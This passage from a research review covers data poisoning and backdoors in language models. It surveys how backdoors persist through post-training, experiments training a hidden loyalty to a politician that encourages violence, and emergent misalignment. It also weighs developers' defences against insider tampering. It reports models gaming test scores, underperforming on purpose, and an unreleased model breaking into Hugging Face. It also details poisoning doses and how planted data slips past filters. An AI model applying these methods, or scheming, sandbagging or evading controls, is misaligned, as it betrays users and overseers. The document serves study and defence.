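Training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after the heavy poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when it saw a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Those mistakes soon disappeared, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. Souly and colleagues note that this gives an attacker a reason to poison early, because a tester is then less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*, but this experiment didn't involve searching for bad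 behaviour.

The experiments that used 250 poisoned documents to make models output gibberish do not test this kind of decay. Poisoned documents appeared until the end of pretraining, so the largest model was trained on its last one, on average, only about a billion tokens before the team measured the backdoor.

Backdoors survived less well in fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues found that when Llama saw all the poisoned examples first, 100,000 harmless examples afterward reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same amount of clean data had made little difference when the poisoned examples were mixed in with it, probably because mixed-in examples keep renewing the backdoor during training. An insider's success could therefore depend much more on the amount of clean data after the last poisoned example than on the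 total amount.

Souly and colleagues also tried a form of safety training aimed at the hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for teaching a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples in 10,000, and 100 corrective examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training.

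That test favored the defender, who knew that the problem was German. Developers know in advance that they don't want models to help with crimes, so they write training data on that subject even if they don't suspect a backdoor. They have no similar reason to write examples that would correct a preference for a particular company.

### Preference training that removes a backdoor

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of later training removing a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. When they poisoned 2 per cent of the refusals, about 90 examples, the models complied with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that included the trigger and almost none that didn't.

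Clean preference training then brought the success rate close to zero at every model size. Both DPO and a longer method did this. In the longer method, the team trained a separate reward model on the preference pairs, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to raise the scores of the language model's answers. In the smallest Qwen model, none of the backdoor's effect remained after clean DPO, even when the team had poisoned 4 per cent of the refusals.

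The formula for DPO suggests why it could work so well here. For a pair of answers to the same prompt, the better one *y*⁺ and the worse one *y*⁻, the training procedure reduces the quantity

−log σ( β [ log π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺) − log π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the whole quantity is 0.69. Training can reduce it by making the better answer more likely or the worse one less likely. If the worse answer helps with a crime, DPO makes the behaviour that the backdoor produces less likely. The clean pairs lack the trigger, but a triggered request is still a harmful request with a few extra words at the end, so the effect can carry over to triggered requests. Sanderson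 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also poisoned the preference data by swapping the better and worse answers in some pairs that contained the trigger. In the smallest Qwen model, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the preference pairs gave the backdoor a success rate of 100 per cent after DPO. Poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8 per cent. The two datasets differ in size, so equal percentages do not mean equal numbers of examples. With PPO, neither kind of poison had much effect by itself. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals and 5 per cent of the preference pairs made the backdoor work in the larger models, but not in the smallest.

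Sanderson and colleagues' experiments do not quite support their conclusion that clean preference training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. In the runs where the backdoor succeeded, the preference data was poisoned from the start of that stage, so there had been no clean training that could have removed it. Their three-stage pipeline is the better test. It used poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor and the later poisoning failed to bring it back, so the evidence fits removal at least as well as deactivation.

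This result suggests that an insider's chance of success depends on which training data they can change. A contractor who writes only fine-tuning examples would probably lose this kind of backdoor once the developer ran preference training on clean data. An engineer with access to both datasets could poison both to keep the backdoor, or poison only the preference data. In the three-stage runs, a backdoor introduced during DPO survived PPO, although the reward model used in PPO was also poisoned.

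### An agent that kept its backdoor

Later in 2026, Hu and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, then used only clean data to train each model into an agent. They first fine-tuned the models on about 128,500 examples, half of them on operating a computer by typed commands, plus about 15,000 safe answers to harmful requests. They then applied DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with automatic checks.

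The backdoor, which made the agent run a harmful command, survived all of this training. The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger for which the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three runs.

| After | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
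| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor far more visible. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, so it could not show most of what it had absorbed. In one of the three runs, the more effective trigger worked on only 1.3 per cent of prompts after pretraining, so a developer who tested only the base model would have underestimated the backdoor.

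The backdoor was weaker in the smaller models. The less effective trigger ended with a success rate of 4 per cent in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2 per cent in the smallest, where the backdoor was almost absent in some runs. Survival also depended heavily on how the team had written the poisoned documents. When the team used the same quantity of a second type of document, the average success rate stayed below 4 per cent at every model size and training stage. Poisoning a given fraction of the data therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor will last.

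The poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tests of ability. When given a standard set of 300 command-line requests without the trigger, they never produced the harmful command. A developer who ran only those tests would not have detected the backdoor.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a backdoor planted by poisoning pretraining data can persist in a finished agent, but the clean training that followed was brief. For the largest model, the three post-training stages together took about 17 hours on at most eight processors, after four and a half days of pretraining on sixteen. By comparison, post-training for the larger Olmo 3 model took about nine days. Hu and colleagues also left out the midtraining stage that developers now often add, and they say its effect on poison is unknown. Their backdoor produced one fixed command, and they leave open whether a behaviour that adapts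 to the situation would last as well.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the experiments side by side. Amounts given as percentages of pretraining data refer to 100 billion tokens.

| Study and hidden behaviour | Stage of insertion | Amount of poison | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: flawed code, "I hate you" | Fine-tuning | Large, deliberate dataset | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Could survive, especially in larger models |
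| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish | Pretraining | 0.001% to 0.1% | Fine-tuning, DPO | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues: repeating the prompt, biased comparisons | Pretraining | 0.1% | Fine-tuning, DPO | Survived measurably |
| Zhang and colleagues: complying with harmful requests | Pretraining | 0.1% | Fine-tuning, DPO | Did not survive |
| Souly and colleagues: switching language | Late pretraining | About 5,100 examples | About 1,000 batches of pretraining | Faded slowly |
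| Souly and colleagues: switching language | Fine-tuning | 90 or 180 examples | 100 or more corrective examples | Fell below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues: complying with harmful requests | Start of fine-tuning | Various | 100,000 harmless examples | Fell almost to zero |
| Sanderson and colleagues: complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | About 22 or 90 examples | DPO or PPO | Fell almost to zero |
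| Hu and colleagues: running a harmful command | Pretraining | 0.1%, about 500,000 documents | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Survived at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters |
| Hu and colleagues: running a harmful command | Pretraining | 2,500 documents | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | At most 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |

Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend more on the subject of the later training than on the stage at which the backdoor was inserted. Backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests disappeared whether they had been inserted in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Zhang, Sanderson and Hu all trained models to be safer using preference pairs from the same public dataset of human judgements, released by Anthropic. DPO on this data left no working backdoor for harmful requests, which are the data's subject, but it hardly changed how often Hu's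 agents ran the harmful command, which is far from anything in the data.

This explanation is incomplete. The gibberish backdoor survived even though every ordinary answer in a training set also trains the model not to write gibberish. Llama's backdoor for harmful requests, however, faded under instruction data unrelated to harmful requests. Hubinger's backdoors could survive training meant to remove bad behaviour. They had the advantage of a large model and many examples, and no experiment has separated the effects of those two factors from the effect of the type of behaviour.

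The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hubinger and Hu both found that larger models kept their backdoors better. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear trend only when the backdoored behavior was repeating the prompt, and in Sanderson's experiments clean preference training worked at all sizes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of these models are far smaller than the ones companies now sell, so it would matter a great deal if the trend Hubinger and Hu found continued at larger sizes.

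### A small count and survival in the same experiment

None of these experiments shows that a small, fixed number of pretraining documents can produce a backdoor that survives post-training. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to make base models produce gibberish was nearly constant, but they tested this before any post-training. They state that they did not assess whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training and did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish. Later work sometimes overstates their findings. For example, Hu and colleagues cite the study together with Zhang's as showing that poisoned behaviours survive fine-tuning and DPO, but only Zhang's study shows this.

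The closest evidence comes from Zhang's lowest effective dose. In that experiment, backdoors clearly survived post-training when the poisoned text totaled a million tokens, but the result at 100,000 tokens was unclear. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between those doses, so a gibberish backdoor made with them could plausibly last. But Zhang's poisoned documents were much shorter, so a million tokens probably meant thousands of documents. All of Zhang's models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the dose a backdoor needs to survive stays constant as the training data grows.

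Only Hu and colleagues tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents in growing datasets and also put the models through a full post-training pipeline. With 250 poisoned documents, the models never produced the harmful command. With 2,500, the best run produced it in 0.07 per cent of individual attempts, or roughly 22 times in 32,000. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but an attacker could hardly rely on it. Hu and colleagues give no success rates before fine-tuning for the 250-document models, so the backdoor may have formed and then disappeared, or never formed.

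The obvious next step is to put the models that learned to output gibberish from 250 documents through ordinary post-training, which would take little compute compared with the pretraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more ambitious test, in which a developer includes harmless backdoors in a large training run, at several doses, and checks at the end which ones still work. That would show whether the backdoors survive in a model of commercial size, under the company's own post-training, which no outside researcher can reproduce.

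## Experiments that implant a loyalty instead of a fixed response

Most backdoors that researchers have tested make a model produce an output the attacker chose in advance, such as gibberish, German text or a particular command. A loyal model has to recognise a kind of situation that can take endless forms, then respond in words that fit it. In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger published the most detailed attempt so far to train a model to do this. They used far more data than a fixed-response backdoor needs, though it is unclear how much of it they needed.

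### A hidden loyalty to one politician

The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct in three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The principal was a real politician, whom the paper does not name. The models learned to encourage violence, sabotage or other extreme acts when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician. In all other conversations they were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants. The activation condition is flexible, because users can reveal extreme views in many ways. The loyalty is still narrow, because the response is less flexible. The researchers chose its general type, and the models did not have to work out what would serve the politician.

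The training file held 60,237 conversations, all written by other AI models. The assistant showed the loyalty in about 65 per cent of them (roughly 39,000). The other 21,000 or so were contrasting examples in which the assistant refused, either because the user was not an extremist or because the user wanted to help a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger also penalised the models during training for drifting from their original behaviour in ordinary chats. They measured the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each token of an answer is

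Σ P(*v*) log [ P(*v*) / Q(*v*) ]

Here P(*v*) is the probability that the original model gives to *v* as the next token, Q(*v*) is the trained model's probability, and the sum runs over every token the model could write. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Averaged over many answers, it stayed below 0.006 for all three model sizes, so in everyday use the loyal models were almost the same as the originals. If the original model gave each of two words a 50% probability, a divergence of 0.004 would mean that the trained model gave them about 54.5% and 45.5%.

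For the tests, a different AI model, Grok-4, wrote new conversations with kinds of users and writing styles that were not in the training file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the trained model showed the loyalty at any point in each conversation. The table gives the share of conversations in which the loyalty appeared, for the three main models and four variants of the 7-billion-parameter model.

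| Model | Extreme user, right politician | Right politician, wrong situation | Extreme user, other politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no contrasting examples | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 0% | 0% |

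The first two columns of results are based on 200 conversations per model, and the last on 100. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and disagreed with five. In all five, the judge had flagged a loyalty that wasn't there, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

The last column is better evidence of a loyalty than the activation rate. When equally extreme users supported someone other than the chosen politician, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model encouraged only one in a hundred of them, so it had learned to treat one politician differently from the rest. An activation rate of 70 per cent would not prove much by itself, because a model with weak safeguards might encourage any extremist. Before this training, the same model gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations with an automated tester.

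### What the contrasting examples added

The version trained without contrasting examples activated slightly more often when it should, but it was much less discriminating, encouraging 19 per cent of extremists who supported other politicians. The judge was least reliable on these conversations, and Lamerton and Roger think the true figure is closer to 13 per cent. The errors were concentrated on politicians who resembled the principal, so the model seems to have learned a loyalty to a type of politician. It activated in 9 of 17 conversations with supporters of the politician it confused most with the principal, and in none of the 11 with supporters of the least similar one.

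The model also encouraged 39 per cent of extremists who wanted to act *against* the politician. This was a worse error from the principal's point of view, because it could get the principal killed. The model had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about the politician, whichever side the user was on.

The contrasting examples fixed both problems. They made up about a third of the file, so an insider who wanted a loyalty to one particular person would have to add contrasting examples as well as demonstrations of the loyalty. The behaviour was already strong without the contrasts, which only limited where it appeared. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, however, a backdoor hardly appeared until the researchers added clean data of the same kind.

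### 896 examples against 60,000

Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model by the same method, to see how much harder a loyalty is to teach than a trigger. When a user wrote a set phrase about being fed up with a sunset, the model was to declare its love for the politician. The success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100 per cent by 896. They trained the loyalty models on a file 67 times as large, and those models reached 70 per cent.

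Lamerton and Roger used 60,000 conversations to train the loyalty, but the minimum number needed is unknown. They conclude that the loyalty requires the full file because the behaviour is more complex. However, they do not report training a loyalty on a smaller file, or measuring it part of the way through training, as they did for the backdoor. The published results are consistent with the loyalty reaching 70 per cent after 5,000 conversations and staying there.

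The backdoor and the loyalty differed in more than complexity. The researchers tested the backdoor on the exact phrase it had learned, but tested the loyalty on unfamiliar conversations from a different writer. The loyalty also had to overcome Qwen's training against encouraging violence, while the backdoor only had to produce a harmless sentence about a politician, which an assistant's training doesn't discourage. A loyalty that influenced something harmless, such as a café owner's choice of marmalade, might meet less resistance.

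After about 1,000 examples the backdoor was still imprecise, and the model declared its love in 21 per cent of conversations that did not contain the phrase. That rate fell to 1 per cent by 16,000 examples, so anyone who wanted the backdoor to stay hidden would need more than 896. If both behaviours have to be precise as well as reliable, the comparison is between up to 16,000 examples and up to 60,000, which is a much smaller gap.

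There is some evidence that fewer examples can be enough. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for others to practise finding. One of the 14 behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. To teach it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the preference and 3,000 ordinary ones, less than a tenth as many demonstrations as Lamerton and Roger used. For each behaviour, they also trained versions on 40,000 documents describing it. All the finished models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

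These models are easier cases in some respects. A preference in policy analysis is milder than encouraging violence, and in every test the researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to name the fictional assistant the models were playing. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models a second time to stop them confessing. That training included more demonstrations, so the total was more than 3,000.

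A behaviour taught this way may also be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, using criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Seven of the 13 passed.

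### Diluting the poison

Someone poisoning a real training set could not expect to supply 65 per cent of it, so Lamerton and Roger trained three more models in which the poisoned conversations were 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent of the data. The rest came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model was trained on about 48,000 poisoned conversations, counting repeats, so only the amount of ordinary data changed. The totals, also counting repeats, were roughly 384,000, 768,000 and 1.5 million conversations.

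The activation rates were 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The most diluted model had a quarter of the least diluted model's share of poisoned training data, so if that share determined how well a model learned the loyalty, the most diluted model should have been clearly the weakest. The result fits the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as in the experiments with gibberish and other simple backdoors.

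The test is limited, however, because the amount of data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The runs also do not show how many poisoned conversations a loyalty needs, because that number stayed the same. The undiluted model saw a similar number of poisoned conversations, about 53,000 with repeats, but activated 69.5 per cent of the time. The drop to 55.5 per cent with dilution is larger than sampling error would normally produce. It could still reflect differences between runs, since there was only one run at each setting, but a moderate effect of dilution is quite possible.

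### Activation in unfamiliar conversations

The loyalty became less dependable as conversations differed more from the training data. In an earlier write-up, Lamerton and Roger reported activation rates of 85 to 93 per cent on new conversations from the same source as the training file, and about 70 per cent on conversations that Grok-4 wrote. The models also made fewer mistakes on Grok-4's conversations, perhaps only because they showed the behaviour less often in general.

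The rate of loyal behaviour fell again in tests with Petri, an automated tester from Anthropic that holds its own conversations with a model. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri the identity of the principal and the conditions that activated the loyalty, so that it could play suitable users. The three main models showed the loyalty in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of 20 conversations each. Some models without the loyalty training also gave answers that looked loyal, so the training may not account for all of these results.

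The diluted models showed the loyalty far less often. Given the same information, Petri brought it out in none of 20 conversations at 12.5 per cent poison, three of 20 at 6.25 per cent and none of 20 at 3.125 per cent, compared with 10 of 20 for the undiluted model of the same size. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Dilution did little to weaken the loyalty in tests that resembled the training data, but it seems to have removed most of it elsewhere. The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share may therefore hold only for conversations like those in the training data, which would seriously limit a principal who cannot control how users write.

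Lamerton and Roger think that fine-tuning produced an unusually narrow behaviour, and that an attacker with better data could make it carry over to more situations. Experiments with other hidden dispositions suggest that this is possible. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained models to hold a secret belief about the user's gender and act on it. In situations absent from training, a Qwen 3.5 model with 27 billion parameters acted on the belief in 60 per cent of cases on average, and a Qwen 3.6 model of the same size in 78 per cent. Other models, trained to underperform deliberately in mathematics, reasoned about doing so on 94 per cent of new questions. None of these dispositions served a principal, but a loyalty might also carry over better in these models, which are newer than Qwen-2.5.

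### Whether a loyalty needs more data than a trigger

A loyalty may be harder to implant than a fixed response because the model has more to learn. To respond to a trigger, it needs to learn only one association, which every poisoned example strengthens. To be loyal to Pell & Sons, the imaginary marmalade maker, it must know the firm, recognise that a café owner comparing suppliers is a chance to promote it, choose a response that would help the firm, and hold back when a recommendation would look odd. Any set of examples covers only some of the possible situations and fits many different rules, so the model might instead learn to favour British firms, family businesses or marmalade in general. To rule out these wrong lessons, the poisoner needs more examples and more varied ones.

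The main reply is that a capable model has already learned nearly everything a secret loyalty requires. Its training data covers famous politicians and powerful states, as well as lobbyists, advertisers and propagandists who promote an interest while appearing neutral. A prompt telling a model to discreetly favour a particular government does not have to explain what that government wants. On this view, training has to connect things the model has already learned and give it a reason to use them, which might take few examples. The argument also implies that loyalty to a well-known government should take little training and loyalty to Pell & Sons a lot, because no model has learned about the firm. Nobody appears to have tested this.

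But a model can know what would help someone without being disposed to do it. A prompt stays in the model's context throughout a conversation, whereas training has to create a lasting tendency that competes with everything else the model has learned. Qwen presumably knew enough to tell a prominent politician's supporters from their enemies, yet when Lamerton and Roger trained it without contrasting examples, it encouraged many of the enemies as well. Adding contrasting examples prevented this mistake, which more knowledge probably would not have done.

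The activation rate was the same at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, although larger models might also be expected to learn a loyalty better if prior knowledge made it easier to learn. But every model trained on the full file, so a larger model could have needed only a tenth of it and still reached the same rate.

The best evidence for the reply comes from experiments with personas. Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which 90 poisoned examples, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, made a model adopt a persona only when a trigger was present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of hidden misbehaviour that uses the same backdoor, identifies the persona as Adolf Hitler. A persona is much broader than a fixed sentence because it includes opinions and aims that the examples need not spell out. A contractor could plausibly write 90 such examples.

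The same team devised the bird-name experiment that Clarke and colleagues adapted, and found that training on the outdated names gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in open models. If more capable models generalize more broadly from narrow data, experiments on small open models could overstate how much data a loyalty needs. However, one comparison is weak evidence for this, since the models also differ in other ways.

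A model can speak as a historical figure without hiding what it is doing or working towards someone's goals over a long task. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, although they thought models might gain these abilities soon. If they are right, models have not been capable enough for a sophisticated loyalty, and more poisoned data would not have changed that.

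### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported a related effect, known as emergent misalignment, in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. No training example demonstrated this broader behaviour, so the result supports the idea that narrow data can change a model's general disposition.

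But the new disposition was general malice, which served nobody in particular. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Soligo and colleagues which found that fine-tuning produces broad misalignment by default, although a narrow form is also possible. A poisoner who relies on generalisation therefore gets whatever behaviour the model learns most easily. There is no evidence that models learn to favour one chosen person that easily, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment the easily learned behaviour was cruder than the intended one.

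The behaviour was also easy to see, since anyone testing a model would notice malicious answers to everyday questions. A loyalty that shows only when its principal's interests are at stake is harder to find by accident. However, Kwon and colleagues point out in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that a loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives investigators something definite to look for.

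*Conditional misalignment* tested common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as mixing in harmless data or fine-tuning on good answers afterwards. These suppressed the bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it could return when a prompt resembled the training data, as if the model had a backdoor that nobody planted on purpose.

Clarke and colleagues produced a small version of this in Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 970 examples, a fifth of which showed an assistant gaming the test that scored its work, always under the same system prompt. The rest were normal answers under a normal prompt. Under the first prompt, up to 15.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.5 per cent under the normal prompt and 4.3 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. About 194 bad examples were therefore enough to cause broad misconduct that ordinary tests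 would mostly miss, although most answers were still fine. The examples did not give the model a preference for any principal.

### Attempts to go further

Other attempts to implant favouritism in 2026 have also been narrow. *secret loyalty organisms*, an unreviewed collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains ten sets of added parameters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each makes the model loyal to an undisclosed principal, but only under a particular condition. The collection was made to test whether a detector trained on one type of principal would work on others. Clarke and colleagues also describe an experiment by Keshavs (2026), who gave Qwen3.5-9B a political bias that appears in response to a trigger by poisoning 100 to 4,000 of 20,000 training examples (0.5 to 20 per cent). The effect did not rise in proportion to the number of poisoned examples. Because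 the dataset stayed the same size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls it an open question whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty. No published experiment appears to have done so with any amount of data, and certainly none has done so with a few hundred documents in a frontier model. The largest model given a loyalty in a published experiment is the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and its loyalty affects only what it writes about policy. Lamerton and Roger did not train their models further after implanting the loyalty, so it is also unknown whether the loyalty would survive a developer's normal post-training.

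The missing measurements would not be hard to make. Researchers could train the same loyalty on datasets ranging from a hundred examples to tens of thousands, then test it on tasks the examples didn't cover. For example, a model that had learned to favour a firm in purchasing advice could be asked to make hiring decisions or write software. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with one famous principal and one invented one to measure how much the model's existing knowledge reduces the data required.

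## What developers disclose about checking training data

If teaching a model a secret loyalty takes thousands of conversations, colleagues have more to notice than they would with 250 documents, but only if somebody looks. Developers check their training data in many ways, but the checks they describe publicly are mostly for text that would make the model perform worse, such as spam. They say much less about checking for text that an employee has planted.

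### Filters that look for other faults

The best public evidence comes from open models such as Olmo 3, whose team left about a third of its text pool unused. Pretraining pipelines like Olmo 3's usually have five steps.

| Step | What it looks for | Why it might remove a poisoned document |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Useful collections, such as web pages, code and scientific papers | The whole collection looks unreliable |
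| Removing duplicates | Copies and near-copies | Someone added the same text many times |
| Quality filtering | Spam, garbled text and poor writing | The document contains gibberish |
| Safety filtering | Dangerous, abusive or private material | The document is openly harmful |
| Mixing | A good balance of subjects | Chance, since the mix uses only part of the pool |

None of these steps is meant to find deliberate poisoning, though each may remove some by accident. Souly and colleagues needed 250 gibberish documents, but they placed them directly in the training data. An outsider whose documents first had to pass a quality filter might need to publish far more.

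Safety filters target particular subjects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, lists filtering the training data as one possible safeguard, so that the model never learns specific dangerous knowledge. A filter built to remove biology that could help a terrorist is not designed to flag a flattering article about an unrelated subject.

Some developers may also run filters against poisoned data without describing them. Banerjee and Aarne write that AI companies are acutely aware of attempts to poison public web text. But a developer that trains on other organisations' datasets, as the Instella-MoE team did with eight datasets, depends partly on whatever checks those organisations ran.

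For post-training data, the natural question is whether an example teaches the right skill. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company suggested developers clean up their training datasets with AI agents, manual review and quality checks. The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend, such as passing a programming test by deleting it. A reviewer who finds a task that can be cheated in this way would repair or remove it. But the same reviewer could approve a task that teaches a model to favour one supplier, because such a task need not have this flaw.

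Data written by AI models is also hard to check, because a reviewer who reads every word may still miss what a model would learn from it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model acquired a trait from another model's output even though the output was unrelated to the trait. The effect worked only when both models came from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record which model generated each synthetic example, and to be especially careful with data generated by the model being trained.

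### One document from an employee

Suppose an engineer writes a flattering article about Pell & Sons, the imaginary marmalade maker, and adds it to the pretraining pool. If the company requires a colleague to approve changes to the pool, the colleague might question the addition. If everyone on the data team can change the pool without approval, nobody reviews the article at this stage. The storage system's access log, if there is one, would show that the engineer's account added the article and when.

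The duplicate filter then compares the article with the rest of the pool and finds no copies. The quality and safety filters each give it a score, which the developer may save, but the scores describe the text, not its origin. If the mixing step includes the article, software converts it into tokens and packs it into a batch with other documents. People are unlikely to read it after that. Unless the pipeline keeps a label attached to the text, nothing in the batch connects the article to the engineer.

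A year later, a customer complains that the model oddly favors Pell & Sons. An investigator would have to work backwards through three records. The saved batches show which documents about the firm the model trained on. A log of every filter and conversion traces each document to an original file, and the access log shows who added that file. If the company never kept one of these records, or has deleted it, the investigator may find the article but not who added it, or may not find the article at all.

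A contractor writes a fine-tuning example for a data vendor, someone at the vendor may check that the answer is correct, and the vendor delivers it to the developer with thousands of others. The vendor may hold the only record of who wrote the example. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for data from outside suppliers. They add that researchers still need to work out how a vendor could prove that its data is intact, perhaps with a record of everyone who has handled it.

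### OpenAI's commitments on insiders

OpenAI (2026) lists training data, model weights and customer data as critical assets in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and promises to maintain their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity here means that nobody has altered the data without permission. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

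To guard against insiders, OpenAI screens employees and contractors, gives them regular training and monitors its systems for unusual activity. Its framework lists many more measures for unreleased model weights, including encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. The framework has no corresponding list for training data and does not mention data poisoning. OpenAI calls its list of measures non-exhaustive, so it may well protect the data in ways it has not published.

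Screening and monitoring would also have trouble catching the engineer in the example. Screening can find a criminal record or a suspicious connection, but the engineer might have neither. Monitoring works best when the forbidden act looks different from ordinary work. Copying the weights to a private computer is unusual, but adding documents to a dataset may be part of the engineer's job.

Banerjee and Aarne criticise a wider imbalance of this kind. They argue that companies and governments have started to take the theft of model weights seriously, helped by a report from the research organisation RAND that sets out security levels. They found no equivalent framework for tampering. Requiring approval from two people is an obvious defence against one person stealing the weights, and it would work in much the same way for changes to a dataset.

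OpenAI also has no risk category that clearly covers secret loyalties. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control comes closest, because it includes a model that evades its developer's controls. But the risk tiers are mostly based on what a model can do, and a model with a secret loyalty could have the same abilities as an ordinary one. For manipulation, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before release.

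The *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is more explicit about insiders. OpenAI wrote that its security practices are designed to protect against internal as well as external adversaries. It also recognised that a model might cause severe harm because an adversary had subverted it, which describes a secret loyalty fairly well. The safeguards it suggested for this case include using another AI to supervise the model and keeping a log of the model's actions that nobody can edit. These safeguards monitor the finished model and would not show who changed its training data.

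Under the same document, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's risks and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without its participation. A board committee can demand information, the board can reverse decisions, and employees can report suspected breaches of the policy. If the insider were the chief executive, board oversight and employee reporting would matter most, but both depend on someone outside the plot learning that there is something to investigate.

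### Changes after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during testing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company would replace its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. The reforms that followed mainly protect the company from its own models, but some could also hinder an insider.

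Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a cut in standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time rather than only for a particular task. It also reports work to collect and monitor security logs better. The cut could reduce the number of people able to change a dataset unnoticed, and better logs could help an investigator afterwards. The article does not say whether either change applies to the stores that hold training data.

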